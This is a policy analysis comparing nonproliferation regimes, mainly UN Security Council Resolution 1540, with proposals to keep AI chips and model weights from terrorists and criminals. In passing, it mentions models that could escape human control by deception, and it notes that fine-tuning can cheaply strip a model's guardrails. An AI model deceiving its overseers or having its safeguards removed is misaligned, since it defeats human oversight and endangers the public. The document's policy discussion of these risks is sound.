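# UN Security Council Resolution 1540, Nunn–Lugar and the Nuclear Security Summits as Models for Keeping AI from Non-State Actors

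## What these regimes guard, and how AI chips and model weights compare

Since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, states have set up several arrangements to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Non-state actors are people or groups, such as terrorists and smugglers, who do not act under the lawful authority of any state. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to pass and enforce laws to keep these weapons from them. Through the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons and the materials for them. Heads of government met at four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 and promised to guard nuclear material better. Two conventions require the countries that join them to make nuclear theft and nuclear terrorism crimes.

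Some writers on AI policy now cite this history as a precedent. They fear that a group without state backing could obtain a capable AI model and do damage it previously lacked the skill to do. The definition used in a US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) report on published models covers models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use weapons of mass destruction, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that could escape human control by deception. Whether regimes that states built around weapons materials can keep such AI from terrorists and criminals depends largely on what made those materials worth guarding, and nuclear materials are the clearest case.

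### Fissile material

A material is fissile if neutrons of any speed, including slow ones, can split its atoms. Each split releases more neutrons, so enough of the material in one place can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and a state that wants to concentrate it needs an enrichment plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Both routes require industrial facilities, and no terrorist group is known to have completed either.

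The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a measure called the "significant quantity". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. The agency cautions that these are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction. The figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, and inspectors use them to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect, so a smaller amount may still be dangerous.

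The same glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn material into finished bomb components: seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium below 20% enrichment. The estimates assume that every workshop exists, that the processes have been tested successfully and that the rest of the device is ready, so a terrorist group would surely be slower. They still show that, for a prepared bomb-maker, getting the material is nearly all the remaining work.

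### The argument for denying materials

The reasoning behind all of the regimes follows from this. Terrorists are hard to find, and hard to deter because they have no capital city to threaten. The general principles of bomb design have been public for decades, and nobody can make them secret again. But a group that cannot run an enrichment plant must steal its fissile material or buy it from a thief, and the material sits in a limited number of buildings whose owners are known. If the owners guard those buildings well enough, the group cannot build a bomb, whatever else it manages to do.

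The argument works for any item, nuclear or otherwise, of which five things are true:

- The item is essential: the weapon does not work without it, and nothing else will do instead.
- The group cannot make it.
- Few hold it, so that there are few owners to persuade, pay or oblige.
- It can be counted, so that a theft shows up as a shortfall.
- It is gone from a place once removed: a site that has given up its stock has nothing left to steal, and a thief cannot take the item and leave it behind as well.

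Fissile material easily passes the first two tests. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes how monitors have long watched its production, both as a constraint on would-be nuclear states and as a warning sign. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the assumption that knowledge alone does not suffice, citing historical cases in which access to design information was not enough for a country to get the bomb.

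*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, put the world's stock at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,810 tonnes: 1,240 of highly enriched uranium that has not been through a reactor and 570 of separated plutonium. Nearly all of it belongs to the nuclear-armed states. Other countries hold an estimated 4 tonnes of the highly enriched uranium and own about 47 tonnes of the plutonium, of which Japan accounts for 44.4. Few countries hold the material, but the amounts are very large compared with what one bomb needs. Japan's plutonium alone comes to about 5,500 significant quantities.

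Nuclear material is less fully counted than the argument suggests. By the panel's figures, about 165 tonnes of plutonium and 8 of highly enriched uranium are under any international safeguards or monitoring, which is less than a tenth of the world stock. That includes some 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium which American inspectors are probably not visiting at present. Only the owners count the rest. Even a careful owner's books do not balance exactly where a plant handles powders and liquids, and the IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Its glossary describes how a cheat could exploit this by taking the material in a series of small amounts or by hiding the loss in the measurement error. Because inspectors do not reach most of the material, the regimes rely heavily on each state's own guards, records and laws to keep it safe.

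The last condition has been the most useful in practice. Once a country ships the highly enriched uranium out of a research reactor, there is none left there to steal or guard. Destroying the collected material is slower. The panel reports that the American and Russian effort to dispose of surplus weapons material has stalled, with the United States ending its programme to dilute and bury plutonium in May 2025 and Russia formally leaving the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement that October.

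Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in the nearly 80 years since the first bomb, and they think that these regimes "likely deserve some credit". They may be right, but the record would be the same if few groups had ever seriously tried, or if the remaining steps were too hard even for a group with stolen material.

### Pathogens and chemical precursors

The regimes also cover biological and chemical weapons, where the argument is much weaker. A biological weapon needs a pathogen (a microorganism that causes disease, such as a bacterium or a virus) or a toxin (a poison that living things produce). But pathogens reproduce, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also notes in discussing biological weapons. A person with a small sample and some laboratory skill can grow more, so weighing stocks is of little use, and a thief can take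 a few drops without leaving a noticeable gap. Hospitals, universities and veterinary laboratories across the world keep dangerous strains, and many of these microbes also live in soil or in animals, so emptying one freezer leaves the other sources in place.

Chemical precursors, the ingredients for making toxic agents, are more like uranium in that they do not multiply and can be weighed. But industry uses many of them in bulk to make pesticides, plastics and other ordinary products, so there are many holders and an order for a few drums looks normal. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals commercially, made the nerve agent sarin from them and released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Governments have responded with export controls and checks on customers. These measures are useful because they can slow a group down or expose it, but they do not put the weapon out of reach,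 whereas guarding fissile material may.

### Chips, training, weights

A comparable AI regime would guard newer things. An AI chip is a specialised processor, sold mostly for data centres, for training and running large AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images. Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer trains a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that largely determine what it produces for a given input. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model without the developer. Running a model, which specialists call "inference", means giving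 it an input and computing an answer, and it takes far less computing power than training.

Most companies at the frontier keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can refuse requests or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes releasing weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety, says that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone who can fine-tune a model, that is, train it a little further on new data, can cheaply strip out its guardrails. The definition that NTIA used allows for this, since a model can count as dangerous even if its developer has added safeguards.

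Sastry and colleagues give the fullest published case for treating computing power as a controlled material. They argue that a large cluster of chips is detectable, that a supplier can exclude people from physical hardware, that computing power is quantifiable, and that a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. These four properties line up fairly closely with the five conditions. Sastry and colleagues also draw a nuclear parallel, in which ore becomes yellowcake and then enriched uranium, much as raw materials become chips and training on those chips yields a model. They correct this parallel in a footnote, because a chip is where the process happens and so resembles a centrifuge more than it does uranium. The corrected parallel puts the model in the place of the bomb material. At first sight, then, chips have much in common with fissile material, while weights are closer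 to pathogens, since a model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original where it was.

### A proposal on the nuclear pattern

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known attempt to apply the comparison to policy. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy rests on deterrence between great powers, national competitiveness, and nonproliferation, which they define as limiting the AI capabilities that "rogue actors" can obtain. They propose three ways to do this.

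Compute security means that governments know where the high-end chips are and stop smugglers from diverting them. The paper proposes that states treat these chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Information security means protecting model weights, and the research behind them, from thieves and disloyal staff. AI security means building technical safeguards into the models and the services that offer them, so that a malicious customer cannot get catastrophic help. Each measure closes a different route, since a group might train its own model, steal someone else's, or open an account with an AI service. If a developer publishes its weights, none of the three measures can close that route afterwards, and the paper stresses that such a release is irreversible.

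They draw on Nunn–Lugar, under which Washington paid to protect its former rival's arsenal because a warhead or a few kilograms of plutonium loose in Russia threatened Americans too. By the same reasoning, they write, the United States has grounds to urge China to guard its AI chips, since chips that terrorists obtained there would endanger both countries. Urging is a smaller commitment than paying, and whether the parallel holds despite that difference depends on the history of the programme. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) proposed a more concrete version of the chip measures to the US government, with licensing and notification for export-controlled chips, mandatory technology to verify their location, and stronger enforcement.

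AI nonproliferation covers states as well as terrorists and criminals, and often focuses more on states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states that commit verifiably to safe practices could buy large numbers of the best chips. A regime against non-state actors has a narrower task, and in one respect an easier one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, but a criminal gang usually has less money and patience than an intelligence service.

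Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs, but see little other resemblance. They argue that civilian and military nuclear work can be separated, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate how clearly nuclear work divides. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, yet Britain and France together have declared over 200 tonnes of separated plutonium as civilian. Their other objection, that AI is mostly built by private firms, is harder to answer. Firms built 51 of the notable machine-learning models of 2023, and governments built two. McNamara (2024) similarly observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the great powers tightly control their own nuclear weapons but have much less control over the companies that lead in AI.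 A government that wanted to guard chips and weights would have to do it largely by regulating private owners, which makes the regimes that work through domestic law especially relevant.

### The regimes in order

- 1991: The US Congress passes the Nunn–Lugar act to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons.
- 1992: The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agree to found a centre in Moscow that will fund civilian work for weapons scientists.
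- 2002: The G8 countries launch the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons and materials of mass destruction.
- 2004: The Security Council adopts Resolution 1540 on 28 April.
- 2005: The UN General Assembly adopts the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, and states agree to widen the older Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material.
- 2007: The Nuclear Terrorism Convention enters into force.
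- 2010: The first Nuclear Security Summit meets in Washington.
- 2012: The second summit meets in Seoul.
- 2014: The third summit meets in The Hague.
- 2016: The last summit meets in Washington, and the 2005 amendment on physical protection enters into force.

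## What Resolution 1540 requires of every state

Before 2004, international law on weapons of mass destruction dealt mostly with governments, and it bound only those that had agreed to it. The three main treaties were the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on nuclear weapons, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged that these treaties did not deal adequately with private activity, although the chemical convention does oblige its members to pass criminal laws. India, Israel and Pakistan also had not joined the NPT. The Security Council tried to close both gaps by ordering every state to control the people and companies on its territory.

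### How the text came about

In a September 2003 speech to the UN General Assembly, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution that would make all members criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within their borders. The British had similar ideas and, according to Datan (2005) in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, had already circulated an informal paper in the European Union that year, which led to discussion of a counter-proliferation committee.

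American and British officials first discussed early drafts of the resolution between themselves, then brought in China, France and Russia, the other members with a veto. The five negotiated formally from October 2003 until March 2004, though drafts leaked freely to other governments and campaign groups. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to running a network that had supplied other states' nuclear programmes, which made it hard to dismiss private trafficking as a theoretical worry. China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the others had removed the word "interdict" from a passage about stopping suspect shipments.

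Six governments outside the inner group asked for a public debate, and on 22 April more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. The Council adopted the text six days later by fifteen votes to none. The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) lists France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States as sponsors.

### The operative paragraphs

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* has a long preamble followed by twelve numbered "operative" paragraphs, which carry the legal effect. Paragraphs that begin with "decides" create duties, while those that begin with "calls upon" make requests of states.

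Paragraph 1 bars governments from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to develop, make, obtain, hold, move, pass on or use any of these weapons or the systems for delivering them. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. They apply "in particular" to terrorist purposes but not only to those, so they must also cover a smuggler who only wants money. A state that passes such a law but never enforces it has not met the requirement.

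Paragraph 3 turns from crimes to controls, and it has four parts:

- **3(a), accounting and security.** States must account for and secure the items in production, use, storage and transport. For nuclear material, accounting means keeping measured records so that a loss shows up.
- **3(b), physical protection.** States must maintain effective protection, which in practice means guards, barriers, alarms and vetted staff.
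- **3(c), borders and policing.** Customs officers and police must be able to detect and stop illicit trafficking. This includes brokering, in which a middleman arranges a deal between others.
- **3(d), export controls.** States must control exports, re-exports and goods that only pass through, along with the financing and transport of such trade. They must also have end-user controls, meaning checks on who will finally receive the goods, and penalties for breaking the rules.

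Paragraph 3 does not mention non-state actors, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that it covers weapons and related materials no matter who holds them, including a state's own arsenal. A nuclear-armed government therefore has the same duty to guard its stocks as a country with one small research reactor.

Paragraph 4 sets up a committee of all fifteen Council members, now usually called the 1540 Committee, to report to the Council on how states are implementing the resolution. The Council established the committee for no more than two years and asked states to send in a first report within six months. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a short history by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes reporting as an obligation, but the resolution only "calls upon" states to report.

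The remaining paragraphs mostly contain reassurances or encouragement. Under paragraph 5, the resolution does not alter rights and duties under the three weapons treaties, or the work of the IAEA and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In paragraph 7, the Council recognises that some states will need help and invites others to offer it.

### Who is a non-state actor, and what are related materials?

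The resolution defines its key terms in a footnote, which is unusual in a Council resolution. It defines a non-State actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" while doing something that the resolution covers. The definition therefore depends on the activity. A chemical company with a government licence for one shipment is outside it, but the company becomes a non-State actor if it ships a chemical weapon without permission. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst stress that the term can cover ordinary businesses, which takes the resolution well beyond terrorism.

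The definition of a non-state actor fits less well where officials and smugglers work together. Datan doubts it would have covered Khan's network, because the lines of authority between the network and the Pakistani state were so blurred.

The resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists" and that could help someone to design, develop, make or use the weapons or their delivery systems. The definition includes dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

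The Council attached no list of the "related materials" that states must control. Peru complained about this in the public debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), and warned of conflicting interpretations. The existing lists came mainly from small groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 40 members, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological equipment and had just over 30. Pakistan belonged to neither and insisted that such lists could not bind non-members. In paragraph 6 the Council only recognises that national lists are useful and calls upon states to draw them up "when necessary". Two states can therefore both claim to control "related materials" while controlling different things.

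The definition covers only items that have already been listed. An AI chip on a national export list might meet it on a literal reading, since someone could use the chip to design a weapon. But the delegates in 2004 were debating missile, nuclear and chemical equipment, and a government that wanted chips or model weights guarded regardless of their use in weapons would need a different text.

### What "appropriate effective" leaves to each state

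Paragraphs 2 and 3 repeatedly use the words "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council defined neither. The sponsors meant to leave states discretion. The American ambassador, James Cunningham, told the Council that each state would review its own laws and determine what else it needed. His French colleague said that the Council was setting goals, while each state remained free to define its penalties, regulations and practical measures. A state can therefore pass a single new act or amend its customs, criminal and nuclear laws, and it can set the length of prison sentences.

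This flexibility probably made the unanimous vote possible, since parliaments with different legal traditions could accept it. It also left no agreed standard for judging when a state has failed to comply. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that many people have questioned the two words because countries differ over what is appropriate. Sharing model laws has since narrowed these differences somewhat. In 2011 the Council asked its committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, which could have supplied some detail, but the guide never appeared.

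### What Chapter VII adds, and why there are no sanctions

Chapter VII of the UN Charter deals with threats to the peace. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as economic sanctions, or authorise military action under Article 42. Its decisions under this chapter bind every member, and Article 103 gives them priority over other international obligations.

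Brazil and Algeria argued that the sponsors did not need to invoke Chapter VII, because Article 25 already commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. The sponsors answered that Chapter VII would remove any doubt that the text was binding and show how seriously the Council took the threat. The British delegate added that it would give governments more authority to introduce strict controls at home. In practice, Chapter VII added certainty and political weight to a duty that the Council could arguably have created without it.

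Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, feared that the resolution might be used to justify force against a state that failed to comply. He pointed to the combination of Chapter VII and a phrase in the preamble about the need "to combat by all means" threats from terrorism. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq only a year earlier, claiming authority from previous Council resolutions, so the fear was plausible. The British delegate replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read the text the same way, since it lacks the phrase "all necessary means" that the Council often uses when it authorises force.

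A state that passes no law therefore breaches a binding duty, but the breach has no automatic consequences. The Committee can report the breach to the Council and draw public attention to states that do not cooperate. But the Committee works by consensus, so any one of its fifteen members can block a criticism. The full Council would need nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions. The resolution also contains no right of inspection, and Pakistan announced on the day of the vote that it would refuse any demand for access to its nuclear facilities.

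### May the Council legislate for all states?

The Council normally responds to a particular war or to the conduct of a particular government. In this case it laid down general rules for everyone, and several states thought that it had no business doing so. Their argument has four steps:

1. The Charter makes the Council responsible for keeping the peace and gives it no general power to make law.
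2. Resolution 1540 is law in the ordinary sense, because it imposes general duties on all states, without an end date, and does not address a specific crisis.
3. States take on general duties by consenting to them, normally through a treaty that each of them is free to refuse.
4. The Council cannot stand in for that consent, since it has only fifteen members, and five of those hold both nuclear weapons and vetoes.

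On this view the rules belonged in a treaty. Algeria made the point about the Charter most plainly, and Iran's delegate denied that the Council had authority to act as a "global legislature" (*Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*). India worried that the Council would both define the rules and supervise them, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" But India did not object to the aim. The day before the vote, its *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* described the draft as a further step in a process that India had begun in the General Assembly.

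Supporters of the resolution mostly denied that it was legislation, arguing that the Council set only goals and national parliaments would write the laws. This reply is weak because a duty on 191 states to pass criminal laws on a stated subject is a general rule, even if each state picks its own wording. Spain, one of the sponsors, told the Council that it was legislating for the entire international community, and took this as a reason to seek consensus.

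The supporters had a better answer on the Charter. Article 39 allows the Council to determine "any threat to the peace", and the heads of government on the Council had called proliferation such a threat in January 1992. Akram objected that the danger from non-state actors might be real but was not imminent. But Article 39 does not mention imminence, and a Council that had to wait until a terrorist group was about to use a bomb could do very little.

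They also had a precedent in Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It obliges every state to act against terrorism in general, including its financing. Spain and Angola both cited it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst count it as the only earlier case in which the Council had used Chapter VII to make sweeping general rules. One three-year-old case is weak support for a new power. Datan also points out that the drafters of 1373 drew on a recent treaty against terrorist financing, which states had negotiated in the usual way. The sponsors of 1540 had no such treaty to draw on, and the duties they proposed were more demanding.

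When states joined the UN, they agreed that the Security Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace. The resolution's sponsors read this broadly enough to cover general rules, while the objectors thought states had consented only to crisis management. The sponsors also argued that treaties were taking too long. Talks on a nuclear terrorism treaty had been stuck in the General Assembly for years, and negotiators were making no progress on fissile material either. The nuclear terrorism treaty was adopted in April 2005, a year after the resolution, which suggests that the treaty route was slow but not hopeless. However, the treaty binds only the states that join it.

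Legal scholars disagree about whether the Security Council had the power to adopt Resolution 1540. Stefan Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, accepts that the Council may legislate within limits set by the Charter. Daniel Joyner (2007), in *Non-Proliferation Law and the United Nations System*, argues that the Council exceeded its powers. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst treat the resolution as valid unless a court rules otherwise, and it is doubtful whether any court can review the Council's decisions. They think the test is whether states accept such resolutions as binding and carry them out. By spring 2005, 112 states had submitted reports, though Indonesia was still questioning the Council's legislative role in 2007.

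### What the objectors won

Council members that had objected voted in favour partly because the sponsors had changed the text. The statements made after the vote and Datan's comparison of the drafts show what each side gave up.

| Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Early drafts called on states to "interdict" shipments if necessary | The sponsors substituted "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" |
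| The text ignored disarmament | They added two references, both in the preamble |
| States might come under pressure to join treaties | They confined the relevant passages to treaties that a state has already joined |
| Governments might have to answer for past conduct | They inserted the word "henceforth" |
| The role and duration of the Committee were unclear | They raised its maximum life from six months to two years but left its mandate brief |
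| Chapter VII should cover only the first three operative paragraphs | They kept it for the whole resolution |
| The text should call for a treaty on the subject | They did not include such a call |

Pakistan had a particular interest in the word "henceforth" because it wanted to protect itself from pressure over Khan, Arms Control Today (2004) reported. Algeria voted for the resolution as an exceptional step, and Pakistan hoped that a treaty would soon take over the Council's role. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst were less impressed by the consultation than the sponsors were, noting that the public debate had led to very few amendments and that the real negotiation had taken place in private.

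### The renewals

The two-year limit applied to the Committee, not to the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3, which have no expiry date. Germany hoped in 2004 that two years would be enough to finish the work, but the Council extended the Committee's mandate by two years in 2006 and by three in 2008.

In 2011, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1977, which extended the 1540 Committee's mandate by ten years and gave it a formal group of up to eight experts. The group helps states that ask. According to the Stimson Center, it has no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, and its members cannot advise a state on which of its many duties to tackle first. Committee members have also disagreed over whether the experts should judge how well states are meeting those duties or only assist them.

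Resolution 2325, adopted in December 2016 after a review, kept the same duties but put more emphasis on assistance and on outreach to industry and to the parliaments that have to pass the laws. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the next review, so the Council twice briefly extended the mandate of the committee, which it had created in 2004 for at most two years. Resolution 2663, of 30 November 2022, then extended the mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032.

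## How far states have complied with Resolution 1540

The 1540 Committee has no inspectors and learns about compliance mostly from governments' descriptions of their own laws and controls. Its experts sort these descriptions into a table for each country, called the 1540 matrix. Most quoted compliance figures are counts of entries in these tables.

### How an entry gets into the matrix

According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the group of experts prepares a matrix for every member state. The experts work mainly from the state's own national report and add other official information, including what the government has told other international organisations. The Committee sends each update to the state for comment, approves it once the two agree on the contents, and publishes it if the state consents. Each field stands for one element of the resolution's duties, and the Committee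 can leave it in one of four conditions:

- "X" means that the state has taken a relevant step, or has pointed to a law or an official practice as evidence of one.
- "?" means that the evidence may be incomplete or beside the point.
- "NA" means that the field does not apply, because the state has declared in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.
- A blank means that the Committee lacks the information to enter either an "X" or a "?".

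The Committee warns that an "X" does not show that a state has fully met the obligation, and that the matrices "are not a tool for measuring compliance". Suppose that a country's law requires laboratories to keep dangerous pathogens in a locked store and record every withdrawal. The country can receive an "X" for that law even if the lock is broken and nobody uses the register. A blank can also mislead, because a state may have a good law that its officials never reported to the Committee.

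### What the 2022 review counted

Every few years the Committee adds up all the matrices in a comprehensive review. The latest, finished in 2022, compared the number of measures on record with the number there would be if every state had taken every possible measure.

| Duty | Share of possible measures on record |
|---|---|
| Giving no support to non-state actors (paragraph 1) | 79% |
| Laws that prohibit the weapons to non-state actors (paragraph 2) | 77% |
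| Border and export controls (paragraph 3(c) and (d)) | 51% |
| Accounting, security and physical protection (paragraph 3(a) and (b)) | 40% |

The share was 61% for nuclear, 58% for chemical and 50% for biological weapons. The total had risen by about 6% since the previous review in 2016. The Committee revised the matrix in 2017 to reduce the number of fields, so part of the change may come from which fields it kept.

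As one would expect, states have generally complied more with the duties that cost less. A parliament can forbid terrorists to own nerve gas in a single vote. Export control needs a licensing office, trained customs officers and an up-to-date list of controlled goods. The state or the owner has to pay for physical protection and accounting every year.

The 79% for paragraph 1 is a little odd, because a state complies with that paragraph simply by not helping terrorists, and it seems unlikely that governments fail at this a fifth of the time. Many of them have probably never cited a law or policy that the experts could record as evidence, which suggests that some of the blanks lower in the table also reflect missing paperwork. I doubt paperwork explains the whole difference between 77% and 40%, though, since the same officials fill in the same reports for both.

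There are few independent checks on these numbers. The Peddling Peril Index, compiled by the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks some 200 countries and territories on their trade controls. It scores enforcement separately from legislation, which is useful because a state can receive an "X" for a law alone. But the index covers trade, so it provides little evidence about the weakest part of the record, the guarding of materials inside a country.

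Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, have passed export-control legislation, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The newsletter presents this as considerable progress over the past decade, and it may be, but five governments still lack such a law 22 years after the Council ordered every state to control its exports. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 said that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to judge a system by, and that how well it works in practice matters equally.

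### Who reports, and who asks for help

By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The number has hardly moved for years. It was already 185 in the *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023), when the chair said that no state had filed a first report in the previous twelve months, and it was still 185 in March 2026.

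Getting 96% of the world's governments to report is an achievement, but many of the reports are old. By 2022, 61 of the 185 reporting states had filed only once. States had filed 539 reports by August 2025, an average of nearly three per reporting state, but the 1540 Committee had received additional information from only two states since its March 2024 briefing. Although the experts can fill some of the gap from other official sources, much of the evidence on a state that reported only once, in the 2000s, may describe the laws of that time.

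The Committee also encourages three voluntary steps:

- **Points of contact.** A state names an official who answers for the resolution at home. The number of states that have done so rose from 136 in 2021 to 157 by March 2026.
- **Action plans.** A state sets out which duties it will tackle and in what order. By November 2025, 39 states had submitted 48 plans, against 38 states in March 2023.
- **Peer reviews.** Officials from two or more countries examine one another's controls. This is the nearest thing in the system to an outside look at practice, but only seven reviews had taken place by March 2023, and the Committee registered two more between March 2024 and August 2025.

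A state that cannot meet its duties can ask for help. The 1540 Committee mostly passes these requests to states and organisations that have offered assistance, a process it calls matchmaking. The Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), delivered that November, counted 46 states and 20 organisations offering help. Yet in June 2025 the Committee had only 33 matchmaking requests on record, from 24 states. It received four new requests in 2021, none in 2022 and four in 2024. In the reporting period up to November 2024, only two states told the Committee what had become of their requests.

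Nearly twice as many states offer help as ask for it. This seems more likely to be because asking is difficult than because most states need no help, since the figure for accounting and physical protection is 40% and the Council recognised in 2022 that many states still need assistance. To ask, a government has to know which of its controls are missing, get its ministries to agree on who is responsible, and admit the gap to a committee of foreign diplomats.

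Costa Rica shows what it takes to get past that stage. In April 2026 more than 40 officials and other participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions met for two days in San José to continue drafting a national action plan. Germany paid for the workshop, which followed a first one in August 2025, and the plan was still not finished.

### The Committee and its experts

The group of experts, which the Council has enlarged since 2011, should have nine members. In March 2026 it had six, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The Committee was still considering how to fill the other three posts. The Committee also had no chair, because Council members had not yet agreed on that year's committee chairs, so the American ambassador gave the annual briefing.

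Much the same had happened in 2025. The 1540 Committee's activity log, *What's New?* (2025), shows that the Council's president of the month signed letters "in the absence of the Chair" in January and March. Ambassador Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama became chair on 29 May. In August he told the Council that the Committee was still working on its programme for the year ending in January 2026, although that year was already half over.

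The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025) summarises the debate, in which the American delegate accused China of preventing agreement on the programme by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. China rejected the charge. Its delegate had argued that developing countries have a right to peaceful technology and that restrictions on it should be lifted. The deadlock did not continue into 2026. The United Kingdom, which traditionally serves as a vice-chair, submitted a programme for the year from February, and the Committee adopted it without objection.

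The dispute about the experts has lasted longer. The Committee must approve their proposals, and under its no-objection procedure a single member can block one. The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia wants it to direct them strictly. The American delegate said Russia had kept experts away from events that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with sensitive subjects, such as synthetic pathogens and chemical weapons investigations. Russia answered that the resolution must not become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs, and that control and oversight are not among the Committee's functions.

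The texts partly support both positions. The Committee can hardly report on implementation without some oversight, but its disclaimer about the matrices is close to Russia's position.

The quarrel has done less damage than the speeches suggest. The Committee took part in 29 outreach events in 2022, 32 in 2024 and, by Security Council Report's count, 26 in 2025. In 2024 it resumed training courses for points of contact after a four-year break. In September 2025 it approved its first technical reference guide, on export controls. The guide is voluntary and begins to provide the detail that the Council suggested in 2011.

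The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. In December 2025 the Committee agreed on how to conduct it, and it has asked states to send updates for their matrices by the end of May 2026. Until the review is finished, the 2022 percentages remain the latest full count.

### Did the resolution cause the laws?

The matrices record that a law exists, but not why the state passed it. A state that criminalised chemical weapons in 1998 because it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention gets the same "X" as one that did so in 2006 because of Resolution 1540. Nor can the resolution's effect be measured by comparing states it bound with similar states it did not, because the Council bound all states on the same day.

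The figures by weapon type are weak evidence that treaties with a permanent staff account for a good part of states' compliance. The IAEA works with states on nuclear material, and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors and a staff that helps members write their laws. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body. Resolution 1540 imposes the same duties for all three types of weapon, so if it were the main cause of compliance, the results should be similar. Biological weapons instead come last, at 50%, though this may be partly because pathogens are harder to control.

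Other factors after 2004 encouraged states to adopt the controls that Resolution 1540 requires. States were joining the new conventions on nuclear terrorism and physical protection, and the United States and the European Union were paying for training in export control. Governments that wanted to buy advanced technology also had a commercial reason to show that they would not pass it on.

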